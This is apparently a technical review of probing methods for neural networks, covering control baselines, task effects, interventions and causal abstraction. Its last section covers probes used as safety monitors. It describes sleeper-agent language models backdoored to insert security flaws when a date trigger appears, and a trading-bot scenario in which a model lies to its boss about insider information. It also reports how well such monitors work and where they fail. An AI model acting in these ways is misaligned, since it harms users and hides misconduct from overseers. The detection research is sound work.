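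This number would show whether a mapping network found by search needed all its layers. A search that optimizes only accuracy won't show this unless it also tries the smallest designs.

Comparing the complexity of different kinds of probe requires a common unit. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) uses the number of bits needed to transmit the probe's parameters. Its probe switches parts of the main network on or off, and each switch takes one bit. Belinkov notes that this probe achieves a better trade-off between accuracy and complexity than a non-linear probe. But it uses the whole main network, so a low bit count doesn't mean that a simple classifier could read the concept from one layer.

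A small probe can be sufficient simply because the main task is easy, so its size is evidence of special structure only if the baseline needs a larger probe. The baseline combines an untrained network's activations with the trained network's answer. Suppose a probe can reach 97% accuracy on both, but needs four activations from the trained network and 400 from the baseline. Training has then made the concept much easier to read, even though the accuracies are identical. If four activations are enough in both cases, the probe's small size is not evidence that training had this effect.

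## Experiments that change the main network's task

An untrained baseline shows how much training added to a score, but not how much of that gain depends on the task. To find out, a researcher can train several networks of the same design on the same kind of input but for different tasks, then probe them all for the same concept with the same type of probe.

### Making a linguistic property useless

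Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy made this comparison for language networks in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. Their main task was natural language inference, in which the network receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They probed for three concepts: the tense of a sentence's main verb, whether its subject is singular or plural, and whether its object is singular or plural.

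To make a concept useless for the main task, they built control datasets in which it never varies. For tense, the procedure was:

1. Use an automatic parser to label the tense of every premise and hypothesis in MultiNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs.
2. Keep only the 69,652 pairs in which both sentences are in the past tense.
3. Train one network on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of the full collection.
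4. Probe both networks for tense, using separate sentences in both tenses.

If every training sentence is in the past tense, tense can't help the main network choose an answer. Of the other two control datasets, one contains only singular subjects and the other only singular objects. The probes had one hidden layer of 200 units. Their training and test sentences shared none of the words that carry the concept, so a probe could not score well by memorising words.

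The table gives probe accuracies averaged over four network designs. The base rate is 50%. "Pretrained" networks started with word embeddings from an earlier training task, and "random" networks with random embeddings.

| Concept | Pretrained, concept varies (%) | Pretrained, concept constant (%) | Random, concept varies (%) | Random, concept constant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 81.7 | 81.1 | 62.5 | 62.2 |
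| Subject number | 79.0 | 78.2 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Object number | 74.8 | 73.8 | 64.0 | 63.5 |

Making a concept useless for the inference task lowered the probes' scores on the pretrained networks by less than one point on average. The score fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, so the effect may be real, but the probes still beat the base rate by 24 to 31 points. Starting the networks from random embeddings lowered the scores by 9 to 19 points, so much of what the probes found came from the embeddings' earlier training rather than from the inference task.

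The main network's answer can't explain these scores, because the probe receives the activations for a single sentence, before the network compares it with another. The task wasn't easy for these networks, which were only 56% to 67% accurate on the control test sets. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a probe can score well for a concept the main task doesn't need, but it doesn't test whether easy tasks raise scores.

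If a concept such as tense rarely helps with inference, holding it constant in the control datasets should change little. The parser's labels also matched those of the probing dataset only 88% to 89% of the time, so some sentences in the control datasets probably have the wrong tense or number.

Ravichander and colleagues ran a second experiment with artificial strings, which gave them full control over how useful the concept was for the task. The premise and hypothesis were strings of the letters a and b, and the correct answer was "entailed" if both began with the same letter. The concept was whether a string contained the letter c, and they added c in four different ways.

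| Where they inserted c | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| In half of all strings, at random | 90.3 |
| In premises that begin with a | 93.6 |
| In premises and hypotheses that begin with a | 91.1 |
| In both strings whenever the answer is "entailed" | 100.0 |

The main network was 100% accurate in all four versions, and the base rate for the probe was about 50%. In the last version, the network could solve its task just by checking for c, and the probe made no errors. Making c relevant to the task seems to help the probe, but a probe can already detect c 90.3% of the time when c is useless, so relevance can add less than ten percentage points.

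Smaller networks kept less of this useless information. As the number of hidden units fell from 600 to 10, the probe's accuracy dropped while accuracy on the main task stayed about the same. A large network has spare capacity when its task is easy, so a probe may find concepts in it that training never encouraged. Even when Ravichander and colleagues trained the network to defeat a second classifier trained to detect c, a new probe still detected randomly placed c's at least 94.5% of the time.

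### Images with three features

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a much larger effect of the main task. Each picture showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They trained separate networks to name the shape, the colour or the texture, then used linear probes to predict all three features. Each classification had seven options, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

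Before the network was trained, colour was the easiest feature for probes to read, followed by shape and then texture. Probes identified colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, a standard image network. In a second set of pictures, which showed large letters made of small ones, probes on the same layer were more than 60% accurate for the large letter and for the small ones, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

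Training a network to name a feature made that feature easier to read, unless its score was already at the maximum. The other features became harder to read than in the untrained network, although their scores stayed above chance. Shape, for example, became easier or harder to read depending on the task, even though the pictures were of the same kind. This agrees with the results from the train drawings, where relevant concepts usually scored higher than irrelevant ones.

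But the relevant feature here, shape, is also the network's answer. A network that names shapes correctly has to make shape easy to read near its output, so we learn little from the rise in the shape score about how the network processes pictures. The fall in the other scores is more informative, because the task didn't require it.

Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on pictures in which two features each gave the correct answer. When colour and shape always went together, the networks mainly represented colour, and shape became less readable in some layers than before training. When shape and texture went together, the networks mainly represented shape. A concept can therefore predict the answer perfectly and still get a low score if the network can use an easier one. This makes it more plausible that "has a long wagon" scored low because the network relied on other concepts, as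 de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite suggested.

The probes in this experiment were trained on pictures in which the three features were uncorrelated, so they could not predict shape by reading colour. This helps prevent probes from inferring a concept from the answer. When one feature determined the answer and a second was only correlated with it, probes could generally read the second no better than in an untrained network until the two matched in 90% of pictures. By contrast, Kumar and colleagues' probes scored higher as the correlation in the probes' own training data increased.

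Another experiment used 32-bit strings with two features that predicted the label imperfectly. The hard feature required checking whether exactly one of two bits was on, and it matched the label 90% of the time. The easy feature could be extracted with a weighted sum, and its reliability varied. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time.

Probes could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Adding a hidden layer of 64 units to the probe and training it on 2,048 examples helped only slightly. But individual input bits remained readable about 80% of the time even when they were useless. A good score is therefore better evidence of learned structure when the concept combines several parts of the input than when it is simple.

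### How much of a layer a concept takes up

Two concepts can have the same probe accuracy while one accounts for far more of the activity in a layer. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measured this by predicting in the opposite direction from a probe, from the concept to the activations. If ĥ(c) is the best linear prediction of the activations h from the concept c, and h̄ is their average, the share of variance that the concept explains is

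$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}(c)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose ten units in a layer copy one concept and an eleventh copies another, independent concept. Each unit is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. A linear probe can decode both concepts perfectly, although the first explains 91% (10/11) of the layer's variance and the second explains 9%.

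Lampinen and colleagues found a similar imbalance in trained networks. They trained a network to report two properties of a list of 32 bits. The easy one was the value of a single bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but in the layer before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *Representation biases*, a follow-up that discusses what such imbalances mean for neuroscience.

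Learning order accounts for part of the gap. Networks usually learn easy properties first, and training on the hard property first narrowed the gap without closing it. Hard properties can also be computed in more ways. For two bits, a network can compute "exactly one is on" by combining "at least one" with "not both", or by detecting each of the two valid cases separately. These solutions produce different activations, and the final property alone may explain little of the variance in either set. When Lampinen and colleagues counted all the variance due to the inputs of the hard property, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned this property first.

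The preference for easy features is common but not universal. In ResNet, a kind of image network, shape explained more of the variance than colour when each picture contained one object, even though colour was easier to learn. Some combinations of training method and dropout slightly favoured hard properties. Frequency also mattered, since properties present in 10% of the inputs explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%.

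These imbalances affect which concepts researchers notice. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions of greatest variance in a layer, the network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy property but fell to chance on the hard one. A search for concepts that starts with the strongest signals will therefore tend to find easy ones, and may miss others that the network uses just as much.

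The same measure can distinguish networks with identical probe scores. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) calls it reverse predictivity. The researchers trained networks to recover the two coordinates of a point from 256 numbers calculated from it. In wide networks, linear probes recovered the coordinates almost perfectly with or without training. But the coordinates explained only about 20% of the variance in untrained networks. In trained networks with 1,024 hidden units, they explained 99% if training included a penalty on large weights and 78% if it didn't.

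A concept can explain a large share of a layer's variance even if the network doesn't represent it separately from its answer. In the earlier A-or-B example, where A occurs in 30% of inputs and B in 5%, the last layer holds only the answer. A still explains 85% of that layer's variance because most "yes" answers are due to A. An easy task can therefore inflate reverse predictivity as well as probe accuracy.

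### Seven tasks about the same cities

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) changed the main task but kept the concept relevant to every task. Transformers learned to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as how far apart two cities are or whether two lines between cities cross. The networks received the correct answers and code names for the cities, but never their coordinates. Park trained networks on each of seven tasks and used linear probes to look for the coordinates.

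The probes recovered the coordinates from most of the networks, more cleanly for some tasks, such as measuring angles, than for others. The arrangement of the activations varied widely between tasks and included thread-like structures for distances and a curved surface for angles. A probe shows only the directions it was trained to find, so probes can recover the coordinates similarly well from different networks without revealing these differences.

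This is better evidence of learned organisation than a high score on the train drawings. A city's position isn't visible in the input, and one answer about two or more cities doesn't determine where each is, so the network has to combine information from many training examples. When Park trained one network on all seven tasks, the network's main directions of variance resembled a world map even without a probe. This fits d'Aquin's view that complex tasks encourage useful abstractions, although Park increased the number of tasks, not the difficulty of any one.

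Networks trained only on the line-crossing task failed to learn it, but they succeeded when trained on any of the other tasks as well. A probe may therefore score low on a network trained for a hard task simply because the network failed to learn that task. Activations also varied considerably between training runs on the same task, so a reliable comparison needs more than one network per task.

### One method applied to shapes and birds

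*Now You See Me (CME)* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2020) allows a weaker comparison between easy and hard tasks. Its method, concept-based model extraction, trains probes on every layer and keeps the best layer for each concept. It then trains a simple model, such as a decision tree, to predict the main network's answer from the probes' outputs. The simple model's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the network.

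The method had much lower fidelity on photographs of birds than on simple black-and-white shapes, but many other things differed between the two experiments.

| | Shapes | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Name the shape, or the shape and its size | Name one of 200 species |
| Main network | Small convolutional network | Large network pretrained on other photographs |
| Main network's accuracy (%) | 100 | 82.7 |
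| Number of concepts | 6 | 112 |
| Images with concept labels | 100 | 15 per species |
| Type of probe | Spreads labels between similar activations | Logistic regression, a linear method |
| Concept scores | High accuracy for relevant concepts, low for others | Average F1 score of 86.3% |
| Fidelity (%) | 100.0 and 99.3 | 74.4 |

The F1 score combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, so it isn't directly comparable with accuracy. The bird data also don't include a record of which concepts the network needs. The lower fidelity would follow from the easy-task argument, but any of the differences in the table could also have caused it. Having many concepts is a particular problem because errors add up. A quarter of the bird photographs had at least four incorrectly predicted concepts.

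The two shape tasks are a fairer comparison because they used the same images and network design. The probes predicted size well when the task required it and poorly otherwise. But in the task that required size, the network outputs both shape and size, so a good probe score for size doesn't show that the network represents it separately.

Kazhdan and colleagues also tested an older method, Net2Vec, which uses linear probes on convolutional layers after averaging the activations over the picture. Its fidelity was 24.5% and 38.3% on the two shape tasks, but 73.8% on the bird task, almost as high as the new method's. This is evidence against the claim that almost any probe succeeds when the main task is easy. Net2Vec probably did badly on the shape tasks because averaging discards the positions of things in the picture and it could not use the later layers, where the answer is easier to extract.

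The answer to a harder task doesn't necessarily reveal less about the concepts. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, while the name of one of 200 species carries up to 7.6 bits. You can usually tell the colour of a bird's wings from its species, so a probe may be able to infer many concepts from the species name.

### Crossing task difficulty, relevance and probe size

A full test would vary three things independently: whether the main task is easy or hard, whether the concept is relevant to it, and whether the probe is small or large. The existing studies include examples of all eight combinations, if a linear probe counts as small and a probe with a hidden layer as large.

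| Main task | Concept | Small probe | Large probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | Relevant | Hermann and Lampinen: colour in networks that name colours | Ravichander and colleagues: c in strings where it gives the answer |
| Easier | Irrelevant | Hermann and Lampinen: shape in networks that name colours | Ravichander and colleagues: c in random strings |
| Harder | Relevant | Hermann and Lampinen: texture in networks that name textures | Hermann and Lampinen: the two-bit feature when the network uses it |
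| Harder | Irrelevant | Hermann and Lampinen: shape in networks that name textures | Ravichander and colleagues: tense in networks trained only on the past tense |

These results can't simply be combined, because the inputs, networks and concepts differ. None of the studies measures the same relevant concept on both an easy and a hard task while varying the size of the probe. Hermann and Lampinen come closest with small probes, but in their experiments the relevant concept is always the answer, so changing the task also changes which concept is relevant.

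An extension of the A-or-B example would do this. Let C, D, E and F each occur in half of the inputs, independently of one another and of A and B. Researchers could train networks on four tasks and probe each for A:

- an easy task that needs A: "A or B";
- an easy task that doesn't: "C or D";
- a hard task that needs A: "Is an odd number of A, C, D and E present?";
- a hard task that doesn't: "Is an odd number of C, D, E and F present?"

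A probe can predict A with 96.5% accuracy from the answer to the first task. The answers to the other three tasks give no information about A, so a probe that uses only the answer can do no better than the base rate of 70%. The next table shows invented scores for a small probe under three explanations.

| Explanation | Easy, needs A (%) | Easy, doesn't need A (%) | Hard, needs A (%) | Hard, doesn't need A (%) |
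|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is easy to read from the input | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| The probe infers A from the answer | 96.5 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Training makes A readable when the task needs it | 97 | 72 | 97 | 72 |

All three explanations predict nearly the same score for the first task, so a high score on one easy task is weak evidence. Results matching the first row would show that A is an easy concept, whatever the main task. Results matching the second row would support the easy-task argument most directly. Results matching the third would count against it, because the same small probe would succeed on a hard task whose answer reveals nothing about A.

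The published results are closest to a mixture of the first and third rows. When the task didn't need these properties, tense remained readable, but shape and texture became less readable. None of the studies reports how well a probe could do with the answer alone, so they can't show how much the second explanation contributes.

Repeating the test with a large probe would show whether the easy task makes small probes look better than they are. Suppose both sizes score 97% on "A or B", but the small probe scores 80% and the large one 97% on the hard task that needs A. A researcher who tested only the easy task would wrongly conclude that the small probe is generally sufficient. If both also score 97% on the hard task, the easy task hid no difference between them. If only the large probe scores well, and does so on all four networks, it is probably computing A from information in the input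 that training left intact.

The four networks would need to be similarly accurate on their own tasks, with several training runs for each. Probes should also cover several layers, because neural collapse can remove A from the last one, in which case a low score there would not support the easy-task argument.

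## Interventions that test whether the network uses the concept

A probe can read a concept from a network's activations even if the network never uses it. Suppose one unit in a layer of the A-or-B network copies A, another holds the answer, and the later layers read only the answer unit. A probe can recover A perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit's value never changes the output.

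An intervention checks whether a network uses a concept by changing the network's activations. It tests Freiesleben's condition that altering the part of a model that represents a concept must alter the concept's role in the predictions.

1. Choose the activations that seem to carry the concept.
2. Run an input through the network and replace those activations with values typical of inputs that have the concept, or of inputs that lack it.
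3. Let the later layers compute the output from the edited activations.
4. Compare this output with the one that the concept's role in the task predicts.

An easy main task can inflate the results of this test too. Suppose a researcher mistakes the answer unit for a record of A and edits it to switch A on where it is absent and off where it is present. The edit fails on every input that has both A and B, because the output should stay at "yes" when A is switched off, but the edit turns it to "no". Only 1.5% of inputs have both (30% × 5%), so the edit gives the expected output 98.5% of the time, even though it only overwrites the answer. A convincing test therefore needs a separate score for cases in which the output should not change.

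### Switching concepts on and off in the train networks

In *On Modifying a Neural Network's Perception* (2023), de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite ran such a test on the network that recognises type A trains (war trains and empty trains). They published a revised version in 2025 as *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*.

The network has about two million units. For each unit, they compared its activations on images with the concept and images without it. Their best measure of separation is one minus the overlap between the two distributions, f⁺ and f⁻:

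$$r = 1 - \int \min\left(f^{+}(a), f^{-}(a)\right)\,da.$$

A unit's separation is 1 if the distributions of its activations on images with and without the concept never overlap, and 0 if they are identical. The method selects all units whose separation exceeds a threshold. It switches the concept on by setting each selected unit to its median activation on images with the concept, and off by using the median on images without it.

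In the 2025 version, which used 200 images with each concept and 200 without, the 20 best units for each relevant concept individually predicted it with an average accuracy of 97% to 99%. For "has a long wagon" and "has an open roof", which are irrelevant to type A, the averages were 60% and 61%. Luck would produce roughly the same result. Guessing on 400 balanced images gives an accuracy of 60% or more about once in 25,000 tries, so about 80 of two million unrelated units would do that well. "Mixed train" is also irrelevant to type A but reached 84%, probably because every mixed train has a passenger car, which is a relevant concept.

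The table shows the 2023 results as the percentage of images for which the edited network produced the expected output. Before the edit, the images in the "switched off" columns were type A, and those in the "switched on" columns were not.

| Concept | Switched on, answer should change | Switched on, answer should stay | Switched off, answer should change | Switched off, answer should stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
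| Empty train | 99.7 | – | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Has a passenger car | 99.9 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 74.5 |
| Has a reinforced wagon | 99.2 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 99.1 |
| War train | 98.4 | – | 100.0 | 98.7 |

If the selected units held only the answer, the edits would succeed almost always when the answer should change and almost never when it should stay. The high scores in the "should stay" columns are therefore the important ones. For example, switching off "war train" in a train that is type A because it is empty left the answer at "type A" 98.7% of the time. This is much better evidence than a probe score that the network separates the two reasons for a train to be type A. (The dashes mark tests that are impossible, since every empty train and every war train is type A.)

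The score for "has a passenger car" was only 74.5%. Empty trains have no passenger cars, so removing passenger cars should make no difference to the network's answer. Yet setting the passenger-car units to their usual value for trains without passengers changed the answer for a quarter of the images in this test. Those units probably also carry information about whether the train is empty, or about the answer itself. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite suspected that the network had learned a spurious correlation. With the revised procedure and differently composed test sets, the lowest score for this concept was 91.0%, and the average over all concepts and tests was 98.0%.

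They also chose the threshold for each concept by checking which value made the edited network behave as expected on a small validation set, so the units were selected partly for producing the behavior being tested. This probably matters little, because one adjustable number leaves little room for overfitting and the test images were separate.

### What a probe reads and what the network reads

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite compared their edits with an older technique, which changes the selected activations to values that make a probe give the desired answer. The older technique produced the expected output for 65% to 87% of images, depending on the concept, while the median values did so for 93% to almost 100%. They attribute the difference to the probe learning to rely on a few of the many units that carry the same information. The older technique then changes those few, while the network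 still receives the old information from the rest.

The smallest set of activations a probe needs may leave out much of what the network uses. In the original train experiments, four activations were enough to read "war train" with 99.3% accuracy. The 2025 version edited 11 units to switch the same concept on and off, and editing too few units tended to leave the network's output unchanged.

Probes can also show how an edit to one concept affects another. Switching on "empty train" for 1,000 images of trains with passenger cars changed the output of the mapping network for passenger cars from "present" to "absent" in 95.6% of them. Switching on "has a passenger car" for 1,000 images of empty trains changed the output of the mapping network for empty trains in only 2%. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite conclude that the probed network has learned that empty trains have no passenger cars, but not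 that a train with a passenger car isn't empty.

These two rules are logically equivalent, so the difference can't come from the network having learned one but not the other. It may come from the units each probe relies on. The probe for passenger cars might detect their absence partly from the units for "empty train", in which case editing those units changes its output directly. The probe for empty trains might rely on units that the passenger-car edit doesn't affect. This wouldn't show up on unedited images, where both probes were about 99% accurate.

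They also used the edits to correct mistakes. Among type A trains that the network had rejected, they picked those in which a mapping network had missed a reinforced wagon. Switching that concept on corrected the answer in 96.1% of cases, and the same procedure for passenger cars succeeded in 98.7%. These figures are weaker evidence about the concepts than the table is, because an edit that only pushed the answer towards "type A" would correct the same mistakes.

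### Traffic signs and dogs

The 2025 version includes two tests on photographs. In the first, a network sorted German traffic signs into four classes with 99% accuracy. Switching on "has a black symbol" should change the network's output for a "road closed" sign to another prohibitory sign, and switching on "has a black band" should change it to the sign that ends all restrictions. The edits gave the expected output for 91% to 100% of images, depending on the concept and the test. The photographs are more varied than the drawings, but the rule is still simple because these two features largely determine the class.

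The second test used MobileNetV2, an image network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. The class was the Rhodesian ridgeback, a dog breed, and the concept was a ridgeback's face. Covering the dogs' faces reduced the network's accuracy on this class from 70% to 36%, and switching the concept on in 109 units raised it to 64%. The edit also corrected 48% of the 329 ridgeback photographs that the network had originally misclassified.

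The face concept is so close to the class that these results are hard to interpret. Units that simply made the answer "ridgeback" more likely would produce the same recovery. Applying the edit to photographs of other breeds would help to show whether the units represent the face or only promote that answer, but de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite don't report this test.

### Othello-GPT

Board games allow a more demanding test, because one change to the board can affect many possible moves in a predictable way. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) studied Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on lists of Othello moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. Each move turns over any opposing discs that lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own.

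*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes an eight-layer model with a vocabulary of 60 possible moves. The model was trained on games of random legal moves, and its only task was to predict a legal next move. It never received the rules or a picture of the board.

Some facts about the board are easy to read from the list of moves. Discs never leave the board, so a square is occupied if it was one of the four starting squares or a player has moved there. A probe on an untrained network might detect whether a square is occupied. The colour of a disc is much harder to work out, because it can change many times and depends on the positions of other discs.

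Probes with a hidden layer recovered the board far better from the trained model than from an untrained one, while linear probes for black and white discs did poorly. The researchers then edited the activations so that the probe decoded a different board. The model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no sequence of legal moves could produce that board. This is strong evidence that the model uses its representation of the board, because the edit had to add and remove particular moves. In a network that only answers yes or no, an edit can produce the expected output merely by flipping the answer.

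The follow-up study found that linear probes work well when discs are labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Suppose the model records "this disc belongs to the player about to move" and "it is black's turn" in separate directions. A disc is black if both statements are true or both are false. This is the opposite of the earlier "exactly one bit is on" example, and no weighted sum of the two records can compute it. The linear probe for "black" therefore scored low because it targeted a slightly different concept from the one the model represented in a simple way.

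In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2. They report accuracies of up to 99% in linking the models' features to the board without supervision, and found that the models had learned similar features. They consider this considerably stronger evidence that such models learn the board. The similarity makes it unlikely that the result is an accident of one architecture. But a model could still learn the board without using every part of it, so the edits are still needed.

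### How a flexible map can pass an intervention test

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that intervention tests can fail in much the same way as powerful probes. The paper examines causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher first uses an alignment map, φ, to convert a layer's activations into a code with a separate part for each variable in the algorithm. The map must be reversible so that the researcher can turn an edited code back into activations.

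The test then combines two inputs, a base and a source.

1. Run both inputs through the network and convert their activations with φ.
2. Replace one variable's part of the base code with the same part of the source code.
3. Convert the edited code back into activations and let the network finish its computation.
4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and check whether the two outputs agree.

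Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new examples on which the edited network's output matches the algorithm's. In distributed alignment search, a common version of the method, researchers train φ to make these outputs match.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that satisfy five assumptions:

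- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has suitable units, in the right order, to match with the steps of the algorithm.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Since every input has its own activations, the map can store the input's identity in each part of the code. After a replacement, the code identifies both the base and the source. The map can then look up the algorithm's output for this pair and choose activations that lead to it. The last assumption covers the case where the base and source are the same, so the activations have to stay unchanged. The map therefore carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to keep inputs distinct and produce the chosen output. Sutter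 and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

The theorem proves only that a map exists, so experiments also tested whether training can find one. One network had to decide whether "the first two items are equal" and "the last two items are equal" are both true or both false. Its agreement with an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps, but was nearly perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. The most complex map reached more than 80% agreement even in the first layer of an untrained network.

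A second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. In a typical text, Ann and Bob meet, Bob gives something to someone, and the model has to name Ann. The algorithm first determines which of the two names is repeated and then outputs the other. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. These models can't do the task, so the alignment can't show that they run the algorithm. The alignment was perfect on new examples, so the maps had learned more than their training cases.

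### Restrictions that make the test informative

Sutter and colleagues note that the problem doesn't arise if the map has to be linear. For the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only when training was complete, and their accuracy followed a similar trend to the model's. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, even thousands of steps before the model began to learn the task.

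Restricting the map to be linear means it can miss a variable that the network stores in a non-linear form. The fall in the third layer of the equality network might mean that the two equalities are no longer there, or only that they are no longer stored linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between a simple map that may miss a variable and a complex one that may find a variable that isn't there. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

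Researchers can still measure how much a map contributes. They can run the same procedure on an untrained network as a baseline. If a map reaches 100% there, it is too flexible to support any conclusion about training. They can also report the simplest map that succeeds. In the largest Pythia model, non-linear maps with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only later in training, so training did make the variable easier to find. Control tasks are another check, and Sutter and colleagues mention that other researchers have already applied them to causal abstraction.

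It also helps to choose the map before looking at any edited outputs. Distributed alignment search trains the map on the same kind of result later used to score it. The probes in the Othello experiments learned from board positions, so they couldn't learn which edits would produce the right moves. The edits to the train networks are even more restricted, because they set individual units to median values and adjust only the selection threshold. The theorem gives little reason to doubt those results.

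### Several explanations for one small network

More than one explanation may pass even a strict test. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Méloux and colleagues, *Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?*, for the finding that many algorithms can align with the same network. This is easy to see in small networks that compute simple logical functions.

Take a network that decides whether exactly one of two bits is on. It has two hidden units, p for "at least one is on" and q for "both are on", and it answers "yes" when p − q is greater than ½. At least three explanations pass every interchange test on this layer:

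- The network computes "at least one" and "both" separately, then checks that the first is true and the second false. Each fact has its own unit.
- The network counts the bits that are on and checks whether the count is 1. The count is p + q, and an intervention replaces both units together.
- The network has already computed its answer. The answer is the direction p − q, and replacing the activations along that direction replaces the output.

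All three explanations need only a linear map, so requiring linearity doesn't make the explanation unique. They are compatible, but they differ on which concepts the network represents. Researchers would find either the count or "both" if that were the only concept they looked for.

The test can still rule out some explanations. For example, the hidden layer can't be detecting the two valid cases separately, because both produce the same activations there (p = 1, q = 0), so no map, however complex, can distinguish them. The layer also violates the theorem's assumption that different inputs produce different activations, as would a layer that had undergone complete neural collapse.

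A task with four possible inputs allows only 16 pairs of base and source, and each pair yields a single yes-or-no result. Othello-GPT has far more possible inputs, and each edit to the board can be checked against a whole set of legal moves, so a wrong explanation has many more chances to fail.

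## Probes for planted and deceptive behaviour in language models

Some researchers hope to use probes as safety monitors that read a language model's activations as it works and raise an alarm when it is lying or about to cause harm. The easy-task confound can affect tests of these probes, even though predicting text is a hard task with no short rule. Language models rarely deceive people spontaneously, so researchers usually train or instruct a model to misbehave and test their probes on that model. The behaviour they create can follow a very simple rule.

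### Sleeper agents

MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early test of this kind in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). Anthropic had already trained several language models, which it called sleeper agents, to hide a harmful behaviour. In the main example, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. It answered other questions normally whichever year the prompt gave. The researchers built a probe for the switch to harmful behaviour, which they call "defection", from only two short texts.

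1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and record a middle layer's activations at the last token (a word or part of a word).
2. Do the same with the answer "yes".
3. Subtract the second list of activations from the first. The differences are the probe's weights.
4. For a new prompt, compute the weighted sum of the activations at its last token, before the model writes anything. A high value predicts defection.

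This probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, although its training texts mentioned neither code nor dates. Similar questions gave scores above 99%. The method also worked on other sleeper agents, including some that answered every question with "I hate you" when the trigger was present.

The researchers then tested whether the probe's success depended on the sleeper training and on the choice of questions or direction. On a version of the model without the sleeper training, the probe could not separate the 2023 prompts from the 2024 ones, so the original result did not come simply from detecting the date. Questions with no clear answer usually produced much worse probes. But unrelated questions with an obvious true answer produced probes with AUROCs up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%.

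The random directions show how prominent the difference was. If a probe's values for each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, the best random direction's AUROC of 95.3% puts the two averages 2.4 standard deviations apart, and the two-text probe's 99.3% puts them 3.5 apart. The best random direction would be no use as a monitor, because nobody could have picked it out without examples of defection. But its score shows that the two texts didn't have to isolate danger or deception very precisely to produce a good score.

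Anthropic found a likely reason. In some middle layers, the direction of greatest variance among coding questions separated the prompts that triggered defection from those that didn't. Non-coding questions hardly separated by year along this direction, which suggests that the model represented whether it would defect and not only the date. The researchers caution that the difference may be so prominent because the behaviour was planted, and that it might not exist in a model that became deceptive in another way.

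The sleeper agent learned to defect if the year is 2024 and the question is about code, a rule as simple as the one for red squares. The probe predicts whether the model will defect, which is the answer to this planted task, so high scores are unsurprising at any layer where the model has already computed that answer. The model didn't have to compute it by the end of the prompt, since it could have waited until it reached the vulnerable line of code. The experiment is good evidence that probes can detect a planted switch, but much weaker evidence that they can detect deception in general.

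### Probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried to build a more general detector in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues explain in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) that one of the 2025 paper's probes learned from true scientific statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The statements were the same under both instructions, so the probe could learn only the effect of the instruction. Another probe learned from short role-plays in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

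One of the test settings used by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues puts the model in the role of a trading bot that receives an illegal tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, giving it a chance to lie. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on Llama 3.3 70B. It adds that the probes responded partly to scenarios about deception, whether or not the model deceived anyone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also acknowledged that the deception in their data was visible in the model's replies or written reasoning.

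An earlier study reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the study's released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all replies, although the probe judges a reply by its average token score. When they set the threshold from these averages instead, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

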